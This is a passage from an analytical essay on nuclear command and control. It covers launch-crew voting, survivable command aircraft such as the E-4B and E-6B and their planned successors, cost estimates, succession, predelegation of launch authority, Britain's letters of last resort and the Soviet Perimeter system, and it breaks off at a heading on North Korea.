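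A cheating scandal followed at Malmstrom, the Montana base. In January 2014 Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said 92 launch officers there, about half the total, had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but James said officers felt they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. In March the Air Force removed nine officers from command positions at the base.

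James said the cheating was a failure by individuals and had not put the nuclear mission at risk. Simulator tests and inspections do give the Air Force other evidence of skill. But the scandal closely matches Feaver's paradox of control, in which strict rules breed evasion. Commanders demanded perfect scores and officers cheated to get them, so the tests became a poor way to find out who did not know the procedures. The scandal is relevant mainly to whether a tired crew would notice that a message was wrong, and tells us little about whether officers would refuse an order.

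### Dead crews and refusing crews

The launch system counts votes, and a missing vote has the same effect on the missiles whether the crew is dead, cut off, asleep or unwilling. Planners had to allow for crews being killed or cut off. Blair's crew knew that Soviet warheads could destroy their capsule and the four others in the squadron, and that the links to higher command would probably fail. If a launch had required all five crews, an enemy could have disabled 50 missiles by destroying one launch centre.

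Requiring more votes would give officers more power to refuse, but it would also make the squadron easier to disable. If a launch needed four votes, it would fail if any two crews refused or were killed. If each centre had a 50% chance of still working after an attack and every surviving officer complied, the squadron could fire 81% of the time under the present two-vote rule but only 19% of the time under a four-vote rule.

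Engineers could in principle give each crew a veto, which would distinguish a crew that refuses to launch from one that has been killed, since a dead crew cannot send a veto. But a single confused or disloyal crew could then stop a lawful order. The Air Force instead chose to let several crews override one that tries to block a launch. A launch can therefore go ahead despite a crew's refusal, partly because the system was designed to work after some launch centres had been destroyed and partly because the Air Force wanted to prevent one crew from blocking a launch.

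The same redundancy would also help carry out a reckless order. Because crews know so little about the reasons for an order, Knight-Boyle argues that any effective refusal has to come from the STRATCOM commander or the senior officers at the command post that receives the president's order.

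## Command posts built to survive an attack

The officers who would turn a president's decision into a launch order work at known locations. An enemy hoping to escape retaliation would struggle to destroy every silo, submarine and bomber, but might do better to attack the much smaller number of leaders, headquarters and radio links that direct them. Strategists call such an attack decapitation.

During the Cold War an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to attack nuclear command and control systems. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018) points out that cyber weapons, accurate conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons now threaten these systems too.

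### How an attacker could cut the links

There are only a few main fixed command posts. The NMCC is inside the Pentagon, and STRATCOM's headquarters is at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, Nebraska. The Minuteman force has 45 underground launch centres. If those centres were the only way to launch, an enemy could prevent the launch of 400 missiles by destroying all 45.

Engineers can bury and strengthen a command post, but more accurate missiles have reduced the benefit. Close to a nuclear explosion, the peak blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance. A bunker eight times as strong can therefore survive a warhead that explodes half as far away. An enemy can cancel that gain by making its missiles twice as accurate.

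A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere causes no blast damage on the ground, but it can damage electronics over a wide area. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off a short, intense burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse. In July 1962 the United States exploded a bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test, and some street lights went out in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. Radiation from the test also lingered in orbit and disabled several satellites over the following months.

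The risk from cyber attack is harder for outsiders to assess because the government keeps its test results secret. An intruder might block an order, delay it, or feed false data to the people deciding whether to give one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must assess the system's cyber resilience every year. In the defence act for 2022, Congress also ordered an independent review of whether cyber and other risks could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the Pentagon's modernisation will replace 1980s technology with digital equipment. The new equipment should carry more traffic more reliably, but its additional software gives intruders more places to look for flaws.

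Acton wrote in 2018 that once older systems retired, the United States would depend on only six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. General William Shelton, who then led the military's space command, acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous monitoring of all potential launch areas. Acton also wrote that Russia was developing ground-based lasers to use against such satellites, and that Chinese strategists advocated attacking them in a conventional war. American officials have since said they are concerned that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, which might be used to disable satellites, as the Starfish Prime test did by accident.

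### Hardening, movement and different kinds of radio

No single method protects against all of these threats, so the Pentagon combines several. To protect equipment from the electromagnetic pulse, engineers enclose it in metal and filter every wire that enters. The Space Force operates hardened communications satellites called Advanced Extremely High Frequency, which replaced a 1980s system called Milstar.

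Movement can protect a command post when hardening cannot. An aircraft that takes off before the warheads arrive and flies for an hour at 600 miles an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 1.1 million square miles, more than a third of the contiguous United States. No enemy can cover that area with ballistic missiles. But an aircraft on the runway is easier to destroy than a bunker, so its survival depends on the crew taking off in time.

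Satellite links carry a lot of information, but they depend on the satellite surviving, and a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere can disrupt them. Very low frequency radio is slow, but it follows the curve of the Earth for thousands of miles and can get a little way into seawater. At 20 kilohertz, a signal in the sea loses about 63% of its strength every 1.8 metres, so an antenna 10 metres down receives about 0.4% of what reaches the surface, which is faint but usable. At 100 megahertz, around the frequency of an FM music station, a signal loses the same share about every 2.5 centimetres, so effectively nothing reaches the antenna.

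The radio link to submarines needs a very long antenna because a 20-kilohertz wave is about nine miles long, and an antenna radiates well only if its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength. The Navy can build enormous transmitters on land, but an enemy can find them. An aircraft crew has to unreel miles of wire behind the plane and fly in a tight circle until the wire hangs down.

### The E-4B

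Four Air Force E-4Bs, heavily modified Boeing 747s, serve as flying headquarters for the president, the defense secretary or whoever has succeeded them. The Air Force calls the aircraft the National Airborne Operations Center, and its popular name is the "doomsday plane". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*, each carries up to 110 staff and mission crew. It can fly for 12 hours on its own fuel and 72 hours with refuelling in the air.

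The E-4B crew can also receive, verify and relay an Emergency Action Message, so a president on board could reach the forces even if the Pentagon were destroyed. *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes documentary footage of the tail section, where the crew stores a 15,000-foot wire antenna for reaching ballistic missile submarines. The wire is about a third of a wavelength long at 20 kilohertz.

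At least one E-4B is on alert at all times, and another normally goes wherever the president goes abroad. *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One* (Trevithick, 2026) describes one aircraft's movements during Donald Trump's trip to the Philippines and China in November 2026. It left Offutt around the time Trump left Washington on 16 November, waited at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa, and took off again as the president's aircraft passed over Japan on the way home. In friendly countries the crew usually parks the E-4B dozens of miles from Air Force One, near enough for a helicopter to carry the president to it. The E-4B can also work as a command post on the ground.

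The president may not be on board the aircraft even when it is nearby, as the false alarm of 1979 showed. Trevithick recounts that on 11 September 2001 officials discussed moving George W. Bush to an E-4B, but Bush stayed on Air Force One while an E-4B circled over Washington. If a surprise attack killed the president on the ground, the aircraft would be useful only if a lawful successor was on board or could reach it by radio.

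### The E-6B and the submarines

The Navy's E-6B Mercury is a converted Boeing 707 with a crew of 22 and two jobs. The older job, called TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"), is relaying orders to submarines. NAVAIR's *E-6B Mercury*, a page by the Navy command that buys its aircraft, says the crew uses very low frequency radio and two trailing wires. The longer wire extends about five miles. The Navy accepted the first E-6A, the earlier version, in August 1989.

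A submarine crew can receive the signal while submerged, without transmitting anything that might reveal the boat's position. Because the submarine does not reply, the aircraft's crew cannot tell whether the order has arrived and has to keep sending it. The low data rate is tolerable because a launch order is so short.

Two squadrons fly from Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and send crews forward to Travis in California, Patuxent River in Maryland, Offutt and other bases. Travis and Patuxent River are near the Pacific and the Atlantic, where the submarines patrol. Spreading the aircraft out also prevents an enemy from catching them all at one airfield.

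### Looking Glass

The E-6B also serves as an airborne command post, a mission known as Looking Glass because the aircraft was meant to mirror the underground headquarters at Offutt. Its crew can relay orders to the bombers and the silo missiles if the ground posts are destroyed. They can also launch Minuteman missiles by radio, using the Airborne Launch Control System.

An E-6B in the air can launch the Minuteman missiles even if an enemy has destroyed all 45 launch centres, so the enemy would have to attack the silos one by one. TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role* describes the main purpose of the Minuteman force as a "warhead sponge", which forces an opponent to use a great many warheads. The force can serve that purpose only if its missiles could still be launched after the launch centres were destroyed.

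From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept at least one EC-135, a military relative of the 707, in the air at all times (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy's 'Looking Glass' Mission*). Even an attack on Washington and Omaha that came without warning would have left a staffed command post flying over the country.

The continuous flights ended in July 1990, as the Cold War was ending. Since then crews have stayed on alert round the clock, sometimes on the ground and sometimes in the air, flying at times an enemy cannot predict. This costs much less, but a crew on the ground needs enough warning to take off, and a missile launched from a submarine off the coast might hit within 15 minutes.

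Unpredictable flights recover part of what the Air Force gave up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft flies for eight hours out of every 24. If the hours are always the same, an enemy can attack during the other 16, certain that nobody is flying. If the crew chooses the hours at random, the enemy can never be more than two-thirds sure that the aircraft is on the ground. A one-in-three chance that 400 missiles could still launch is a serious risk for someone planning a disarming strike, though it is a far weaker deterrent than the certainty the EC-135 crews used to provide.

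The Navy took over Looking Glass in 1998, when the E-6B replaced the EC-135. Since then a single fleet, now 16 aircraft, has done both jobs.

### What spare routes are worth

Planners pay for overlapping systems because several unreliable routes can be very reliable together. Suppose a launch order can travel by five routes, perhaps a cable, a satellite, a ground transmitter and two kinds of aircraft, and each has a 60% chance of surviving an attack. If the routes fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the order gets through about 99% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the routes tend to fail together.

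Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an event that disables all five routes at once, such as a software flaw in equipment they share. The order then gets through only if that event does not happen and at least one route survives, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

| Number of routes, each 60% likely to survive | Order gets through if failures are independent | Order gets through with a 10% chance of a common failure |
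|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 76% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 90% |

Going from five routes to ten adds less than one percentage point in the right-hand column. Halving the chance of the common failure, with the same five routes, raises the figure from 89% to 94%. After the first few routes, making them different from one another helps more than adding more. If ten satellites share one design, whatever disables one may well disable the rest.

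A single accident or technical fault can also disable several command aircraft at once. In 2017 a tornado at Offutt left the Air Force with only one active E-4B for months. Any fault that grounded the E-6Bs would cut both the airborne link to the submarines and the ability to launch Minuteman missiles from the air.

Spare communication routes protect only against the failure of other routes. If the one person entitled to give the order had a 70% chance of surviving, five good radio routes would give the order about a 69% chance of getting through, and no number of extra aircraft could raise that above 70%.

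### The replacements at the end of 2026

All these aircraft are old, and the Pentagon is replacing them through three programmes that do not match the present division of work.

| Job | Aircraft now | Planned successor | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying headquarters for national leaders | 4 E-4Bs, Air Force | 6 to 8 E-4Cs, Air Force | Test flights under way |
| Relay to submarines (TACAMO) | 16 E-6Bs, Navy | 31 E-130Js, Navy | In design, with operational testing from June 2033 at the earliest |
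| Looking Glass, including airborne launch | The same 16 E-6Bs | "Looking Glass-Next", Air Force | Type of aircraft not announced |

The E-4C is the furthest along. The Air Force awarded the Sierra Nevada Corporation a $13 billion contract in April 2024, and the company bought five used 747-8s from Korean Air to convert. The first flew on 7 August 2025. *SAOC begins flight testing* (Mesch, 2025) says the flights are meant to establish the technical baseline for the design, so they do not test the aircraft as a command post. The company will install the mission equipment afterwards.

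A detailed design review will run from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, through fiscal 2029. General Stephen Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in 2026 that the first E-4C should reach Offutt in the early 2030s. Deliveries will continue through 2036, but Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the E-4B airframes will reach the end of their useful life in roughly 2033, which leaves little room for delay. The Air Force wants at least six aircraft but has five airframes. Boeing closed the 747 production line in 2022, so any more will have to be bought second-hand.

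The Navy's E-130J Phoenix II will do only the submarine relay. A Pentagon report dated April 2026, cited in TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*, lists six development aircraft and 25 production aircraft. The average cost, including research, is $732.8 million per aircraft, or about $22.7 billion for the fleet.

The E-130J is a modified C-130J, a four-engine propeller cargo aircraft, so it will fly lower and more slowly than the E-6B and take longer to reach its station. But it can use many small or rough airfields that the E-6B cannot. That is a sensible trade because the crew's main danger is being caught on the ground, and an enemy would find it much harder to watch or destroy every airfield where an E-130J might be parked.

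Fitting the equipment into the smaller aircraft has been difficult. Contractors are having to redesign existing mission systems to make them lighter, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Navy has put off the decision to begin low-rate production by about a year. The programme office told GAO that it was on track and was building a basic version first, then improving it in steps. GAO replied that the office had provided no supporting documents and that GAO's analysis showed the opposite. The Navy is extending the E-6Bs' service life to fiscal 2038 and plans to keep them flying until the E-130Js are ready.

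Because the E-130J will not carry out Looking Glass, the Air Force is taking that mission back after more than 25 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reported in April 2026 that the service expected to approve an acquisition strategy between July and September. It could buy a new type of aircraft or give the job to the E-4C. Congress also told it to consider the C-130J. According to Breaking Defense, the compromise text of the 2026 defence act withheld part of the Air Force secretary's travel money until a report on the strategy arrived. TWZ reported in August that the programme was still at a very early stage. The Air Force does not appear to have announced a choice by early December.

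Using the E-4C would avoid paying for another aircraft type. The Air Force once fitted an E-4B with the airborne launch equipment as a trial, but decided that using 747s for Looking Glass would cost too much. A fleet of six to eight would also have to keep one aircraft on alert for national leaders and another following the president, while others were in maintenance. The flying headquarters and the airborne launch system would both depend on one aircraft type with one main base, at Offutt. The calculation above suggests a separate type would have some value in itself, though nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it would be worth the price.

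The Air Force requested only $65 million for Looking Glass-Next in fiscal 2027 but expects to need $409.5 million in 2028. It requested $2.2 billion for the E-4C in 2027 and plans to spend more than $10 billion developing it over five years.

### What the whole system costs

The aircraft account for only part of the $154 billion that the Congressional Budget Office estimates NC3 will cost over ten years (CBO, 2025). About half of the total, $78 billion, is for early warning, with $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. Modernisation accounts for $79 billion of the total, and the rest pays for running existing systems.

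The real figure will probably be higher. CBO assumed that every programme would keep to its budget, then added a separate allowance for the overruns that such programmes usually have. For all the Pentagon's nuclear spending, the allowance is $78 billion on top of $572 billion, or about 14%. CBO did not split it by programme, but the same rate would take NC3 to about $175 billion. The estimate also rests on plans from March 2024, before the Navy published the size of the E-130J fleet and before the Air Force had a budget line for Looking Glass-Next. A more recent total is less useful because it combines NC3 with the nuclear triad. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the 2027 budget contained $71 billion for the two together.

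### Systems shared with conventional forces

Many systems that serve nuclear forces also serve ordinary military operations. Early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. The hardened communications satellites carry traffic for both nuclear and conventional forces, and E-4Bs fly the defense secretary on routine trips. Specialists call this entanglement, and Acton worries that it gives an enemy a reason to attack nuclear command systems in a war that neither side wants to become nuclear.

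Acton's example is a conventional war in Europe or Asia in which American missile defences are working well. If Russia or China were losing, it might blind the American warning satellites to get its conventional missiles through. Washington could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review had threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command or warning systems. Acton believed no previous administration had said this explicitly.

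Because the warning satellites also support conventional missile defence, an attack on them is weaker evidence that a nuclear strike is coming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a conventional war there is a 1% chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an enemy preparing one would certainly attack the satellites first. Suppose also that one in five enemies with no such plan would attack them anyway, to get past missile defences. An attack on the satellites then raises the chance that a nuclear strike is coming from 1% to about 5%. If the satellites had no conventional use, and only one in a thousand enemies with no nuclear plan would attack them, the same attack would raise the chance to about 91%.

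Acton accepts that a nuclear response might make sense when the chance of an incoming nuclear strike is 91%. When the chance is 5%, it would be wrong 19 times out of 20, after an attack that had probably killed nobody. He doubts that Moscow or Beijing would believe the threat, and if they called the bluff, a president would have to choose between backing down and starting a nuclear war. The president would also have fewer working sensors than the day before, and would face a 5% chance of an incoming nuclear strike, which is not small.

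Sharing is far cheaper than building two complete systems, and crews find faults sooner in equipment they use every day. The ambiguity may also deter attacks, since an enemy that cannot be sure how Washington would interpret an attack on a satellite has a reason to leave it alone. American officials have encouraged this caution by saying that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. Whether this works depends on what an enemy close to losing a conventional war would believe, and nobody has evidence about that. Acton's scenario seems the more worrying one because the enemy in it is desperate, and desperate governments are the most likely to take the risk.

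Acton does not think separating the two systems would work well. It would be expensive, and some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a satellite that detects their launches serves both purposes. He proposed instead making the system hard to disable by putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that are in orbit for other reasons, as the United States did with AFSATCOM, a Cold War communications system. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many of them to gain much.

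The Pentagon has moved part of the way toward Acton's proposal. In 2024 Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force official in charge of buying space systems, called the next generation of large warning satellites a "bridge" to a more numerous and resilient set in lower orbits, and CBO's estimate includes Space Force plans for many more warning and tracking satellites. These are dedicated satellites, whereas Acton had in mind sensors carried on other satellites, but they answer his main complaint that the 2018 plans would merely replace a few vulnerable satellites with a few newer ones. With more satellites, a president who did not know why an enemy had shot one down would still have enough working sensors to wait and find out.

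The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have discussed integrating the nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, and that the department wants to use commercial systems in future NC3. Commercial networks would add routes that differ from the military ones, making it more likely that an order gets through. But they would also give an enemy fighting a conventional war many more targets whose loss might make a president worry about the nuclear forces.

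## Launching when the president is dead or cannot be reached

A command aircraft that survives an attack is of little use if nobody in contact with it is authorised to give a launch order. Governments have prepared for this by naming successors, giving commanders permission in advance, leaving written orders, and building equipment that can pass on an order after the leaders are dead. All of these make retaliation more certain, but most also make it possible for weapons to be fired when no living leader has decided to do so.

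### Finding the next president

American law relies on succession. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice president becomes president as soon as the president dies. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 puts the Speaker of the House next in line, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet secretaries, in the order in which Congress created their departments. The successor takes over sole authority to order a launch. Because the number of people who can give the order does not grow, succession adds less risk of an unauthorised launch than any other arrangement.

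Succession makes retaliation more certain only if officers can quickly find the successor and confirm who it is. The vice president is the easiest case, since an aide now follows the vice president with a second satchel. Burr (2025) shows that this took time to become routine. Dwight Eisenhower agreed with his vice president, Richard Nixon, that Nixon would take over the president's powers if Eisenhower were incapacitated, and Nixon had a military aide and presumably a satchel. Lyndon Johnson sent his satchel back when he was vice president, and there is no record of another vice president having one until Walter Mondale.

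Further down the line of succession, the arrangements are mostly secret. *Raven Rock* (2017), by the journalist Garrett Graff, describes a government office that tracks where each successor is. When the president, vice president and Congress gather in one room, one cabinet member stays away. Dan Glickman, who stayed away in 1997 as agriculture secretary, has recalled that an officer with a satchel went with him. Public accounts do not explain how the NMCC would identify a successor who had no aide or card.

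Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that more than a handful of the people on the list would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and they fear that succession would be too slow. They also consider an alternative, devolution, in which command of the forces passes from the president to the defense secretary and then to the most senior surviving officers. Devolution would be quicker, but they think it is legally shaky, and it could produce "multiple presidents" as officials lost and regained radio contact.

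Succession under the 1947 Act has a milder form of the same problem. A Speaker who could not be reached at first can later take over from a cabinet secretary who has been acting as president and may already have ordered a launch.

Settling who is in command is harder when the president is injured than when the president is dead. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan on 30 March 1981, Vice President George H. W. Bush was on an aircraft over Texas that had no secure voice link. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters at the White House that the secretary of state was next in line after the vice president, leaving out the Speaker and the president pro tempore. He then said, "I am in control here". Haig later said he had meant only that he was running things in the building until Bush returned.

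Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped the discussion in the White House Situation Room and published excerpts in 2001. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had ordered some bomber crews to a higher state of readiness, and Haig argued with him about whether that order had raised the alert and who was entitled to raise it. White House lawyers had prepared the papers for transferring power to Bush under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, but an aide, Richard Darman, locked them in his safe and nobody signed them.

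The only person who could lawfully order a launch was therefore under anaesthetic for several hours. If a missile warning had arrived, Bush and a majority of the cabinet could have declared Reagan unable to serve, but they would have had to do it in minutes, with Bush in the air. The officers on duty might well have accepted an order from Bush or Weinberger without that declaration. Before an operation in 1985, Reagan signed a letter passing his powers to Bush for about eight hours, and later presidents have done the same before being sedated.

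### LeMay's understanding and Eisenhower's instructions

In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, argued that senior officers had to be able to act without waiting for a presidential successor if a surprise Soviet attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers write that he later believed he had gained that authority in practice.

LeMay gave his own account in a 1984 interview with Air Force historians. He recalled that while the civilian Atomic Energy Commission still had custody of the bombs, he sent someone to talk to the man who held the key. They reached an understanding that if they woke one morning and Washington was gone, LeMay would take the bombs. The story relies on his memory of events more than thirty years earlier. If it is true, this was a private arrangement between two officials, and nothing in the account suggests that President Harry Truman knew of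 it.

In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have turned a plan for retaliation into first use, based on one general's reading of the intelligence.

Eisenhower replaced such understandings with written permission. He began in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for air defence, and on 22 May 1957 he signed a wider authorisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* explains the purpose of this authorisation to the head of the Strategic Air Command. Because an attack might disrupt communications, named commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and its forces when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide.

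Settling the detailed instructions took until 1959, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening them. Burr (2001) publishes the text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The instructions applied to a missile launched at the United States from a submarine, a nuclear attack on the country, an air or missile attack on a major American force, and a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces on an area abroad that a major American force occupied. They did not cover minor clashes. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

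Eisenhower also limited knowledge of the instructions to six or seven top commanders, who would read them and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that letting a "local commander" decide would be "getting pretty far out". The National Security Archive, a research centre that got many of these papers declassified, gives the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe as an example of such a commander. He was not to receive the authority without the president's specific approval.

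The surviving instructions for the Atlantic commander, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contain two further checks on retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. The commander had to confirm the attack by a set procedure, then warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

The weak point of the instructions was that, apart from the reference to missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany and the commander in Europe could not reach Washington in time, he could have started a nuclear war. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this but that it matched NATO's plans, which relied on using nuclear weapons early.

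### What later presidents did with them

John Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions, and in March 1964 Johnson approved an updated version, by then code-named "Furtherance". *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes notes that Johnson's military aide took at a briefing that month. If commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would be in charge, and if there was no vice president, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, would be. There was no vice president at the time, and the next in line by law was the Speaker of the House, John McCormack, who is not mentioned in the notes. This matches Feaver and Geers's prediction that in practice command would soon stop following the legal order of succession.

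By 1968 President Johnson's advisers had noticed that if the president was killed or could not be found during an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. On 14 October 1968 the advisers unanimously recommended letting commanders choose a limited response against the country that had attacked, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson of the existing instructions, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

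The record after that is sparse. The Pentagon briefed the commanders in November 1968, and the papers went to Henry Kissinger, Rostow's successor, but Burr found nothing to show whether Nixon changed the policy. Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions. When the first documents came out in 1998, a White House official declined to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of the policy still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). In 2001 the Pentagon kept parts of Eisenhower's instructions secret, apparently because they related to war plans then in force.

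None of this shows that any predelegation still exists. The unnamed sources of 1998 may have meant something narrow, and old wording can remain in a war plan after the permission it refers to has ended. Burr suggested in 2012 that plans for continuity of government, which aim to keep at least one successor alive and in contact, might have replaced predelegation. The Pentagon's 2024 reaffirmation of sole authority does not rule it out, because presidents also had that authority in the 1960s and used it to issue the predelegation instructions.

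### How many people to trust

Feaver and Geers still see advantages in predelegation. It costs almost nothing compared with radio networks built to survive any attack, it keeps legal authority with an elected president, and the president can write the terms as tightly as necessary. Their main objection is that a commander given this permission could misuse it. Predelegation has to work when every link to the president is broken, so the commander must already hold the codes and everything else a genuine order requires, and could use them to issue an unauthorised order that looked genuine to every crew that received it.

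A calculation with invented numbers shows why a president would want few such commanders. Suppose each has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and still being in contact with some weapons, and a 0.1% chance each year of misusing the permission.

| Commanders with permission | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of at least one wrongful use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.3% |
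| 7 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 14 | 99.99% | 1.4% |

Each extra commander adds less to the chance of retaliation than the one before, but the same amount to the risk. On these figures, the first seven provide almost all the benefit. Eisenhower stopped at about that number, though he presumably did not make this calculation. The real trade-off would be worse, because an attacker would target all the headquarters together, and in a crisis one misleading report could reach every commander at once.

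Eisenhower's instructions could do a great deal to help the United States retaliate, but secrecy made them much less useful as a deterrent. They could deter Soviet leaders only in so far as Moscow guessed at their existence. The American public record contained nothing definite about them until the 1980s. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, feared that if the instructions leaked, allies would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

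### Orders left in a safe

On taking office, each British prime minister handwrites an order in four identical letters, one for each of the Royal Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe on board. The captain opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government and no one with authority can be reached. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

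No outsider has seen one of the letters. Peter Hennessy, the historian who has written most about them, describes the choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving it to the captain's judgement, or putting the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary. Denis Healey, who had been one of the ministers named to decide in the prime minister's place if he was dead, said he would not have retaliated.

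The letters make it much more certain that a British submarine could retaliate, since its crew needs no unlock code from London, but they add less certainty that it would, because a letter may forbid it. An enemy cannot know what the prime minister wrote, and that uncertainty helps deter an attack whatever the orders are.

The risk lies in the decision to open the safe. A submarine on patrol receives little communication even in normal times, so the captain has to judge whether silence means that the government has been destroyed or that a transmitter has failed. Hennessy reports that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter's author may also have written it years before, without knowing who would attack or why.

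Donald Trump appeared to claim a similar arrangement in July 2026. He posted on 11 July that 1,000 missiles were "Locked and Loaded" and aimed at Iran, with thousands more to follow if its government carried out its threat to assassinate him. If Trump died, Vice President JD Vance would immediately become commander in chief and decide on any retaliation, according to an Associated Press story published by Gulf News as *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran* and by PBS News as *Trump suggests he has left a standing order to attack Iran* (2026). The White House did not immediately answer questions about what would happen to Trump's orders.

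Trump's post mentioned missiles but not nuclear weapons, and the United States was then exchanging conventional strikes with Iran. But the legal point would be the same for conventional and nuclear weapons. Graff told the Associated Press that the United States has never used a technical "dead man's switch". He is probably right about machinery, though the instructions Johnson changed in 1968 came close to one on paper.

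Eisenhower's instructions also stayed in force for years after his term, so a standing order does not necessarily lapse when the president who gave it dies. After an assassination, however, a successor is alive and can be reached, which by its own terms ended Eisenhower's permission. Vance could cancel Trump's order or adopt it as his own. The danger would come in the minutes before Vance said anything, if officers with weapons ready believed they already had their instructions.

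### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the "Dead Hand", to do part of the work of launching missiles when leaders are dead or cannot be reached. Former insiders say the system includes people, although it is usually pictured as a computer that fires Russia's missiles if it senses a nuclear attack.

The fullest account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on the system, in his 2003 book and in interviews with the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). Perimeter is built around a small number of command rockets in heavily protected silos. Once launched, a command rocket flies over the country and broadcasts a launch order by radio to the missiles below. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket passed an order to a heavy missile at another site, which then lifted off. The system went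 on duty in early 1985.

By Yarynich's account, the command rockets could be launched only if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, links with the leaders and the General Staff had failed, and sensors for light, radiation, shock and pressure had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A few duty officers in a deep bunker then decided whether to launch. The designers had considered a version with no people in it, but Yarynich said the military rejected it.

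Insiders do not fully agree on whether the system, once turned on, could launch automatically. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that the sensors could then trigger a launch without further human action. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the same project that the chief of the General Staff had rejected an automatic trigger. Yarynich's account deserves more weight because it is the most detailed and Surikov supports it on the main point. In all three accounts the system is dormant until people activate it, so none of them supports the legend that it could start a war by itself in peacetime.

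Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its present conditions for launch are secret. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order, but as far as is known they had no sensors and needed an order from a command post.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. A leader with an uncertain warning and a few minutes to act could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed response has the same purpose. The argument is good, but it depends on the leader trusting the system and on officers who have lost contact with Moscow correctly judging what the sensors show. In a conventional war, attacks on command posts could break the links while a single nuclear explosion, perhaps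 accidental, set off the sensors. The few officers in the bunker would then have to decide whether to launch, though no one had meant to leave them that decision. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so for years it could not deter anyone.

### North Korea's law

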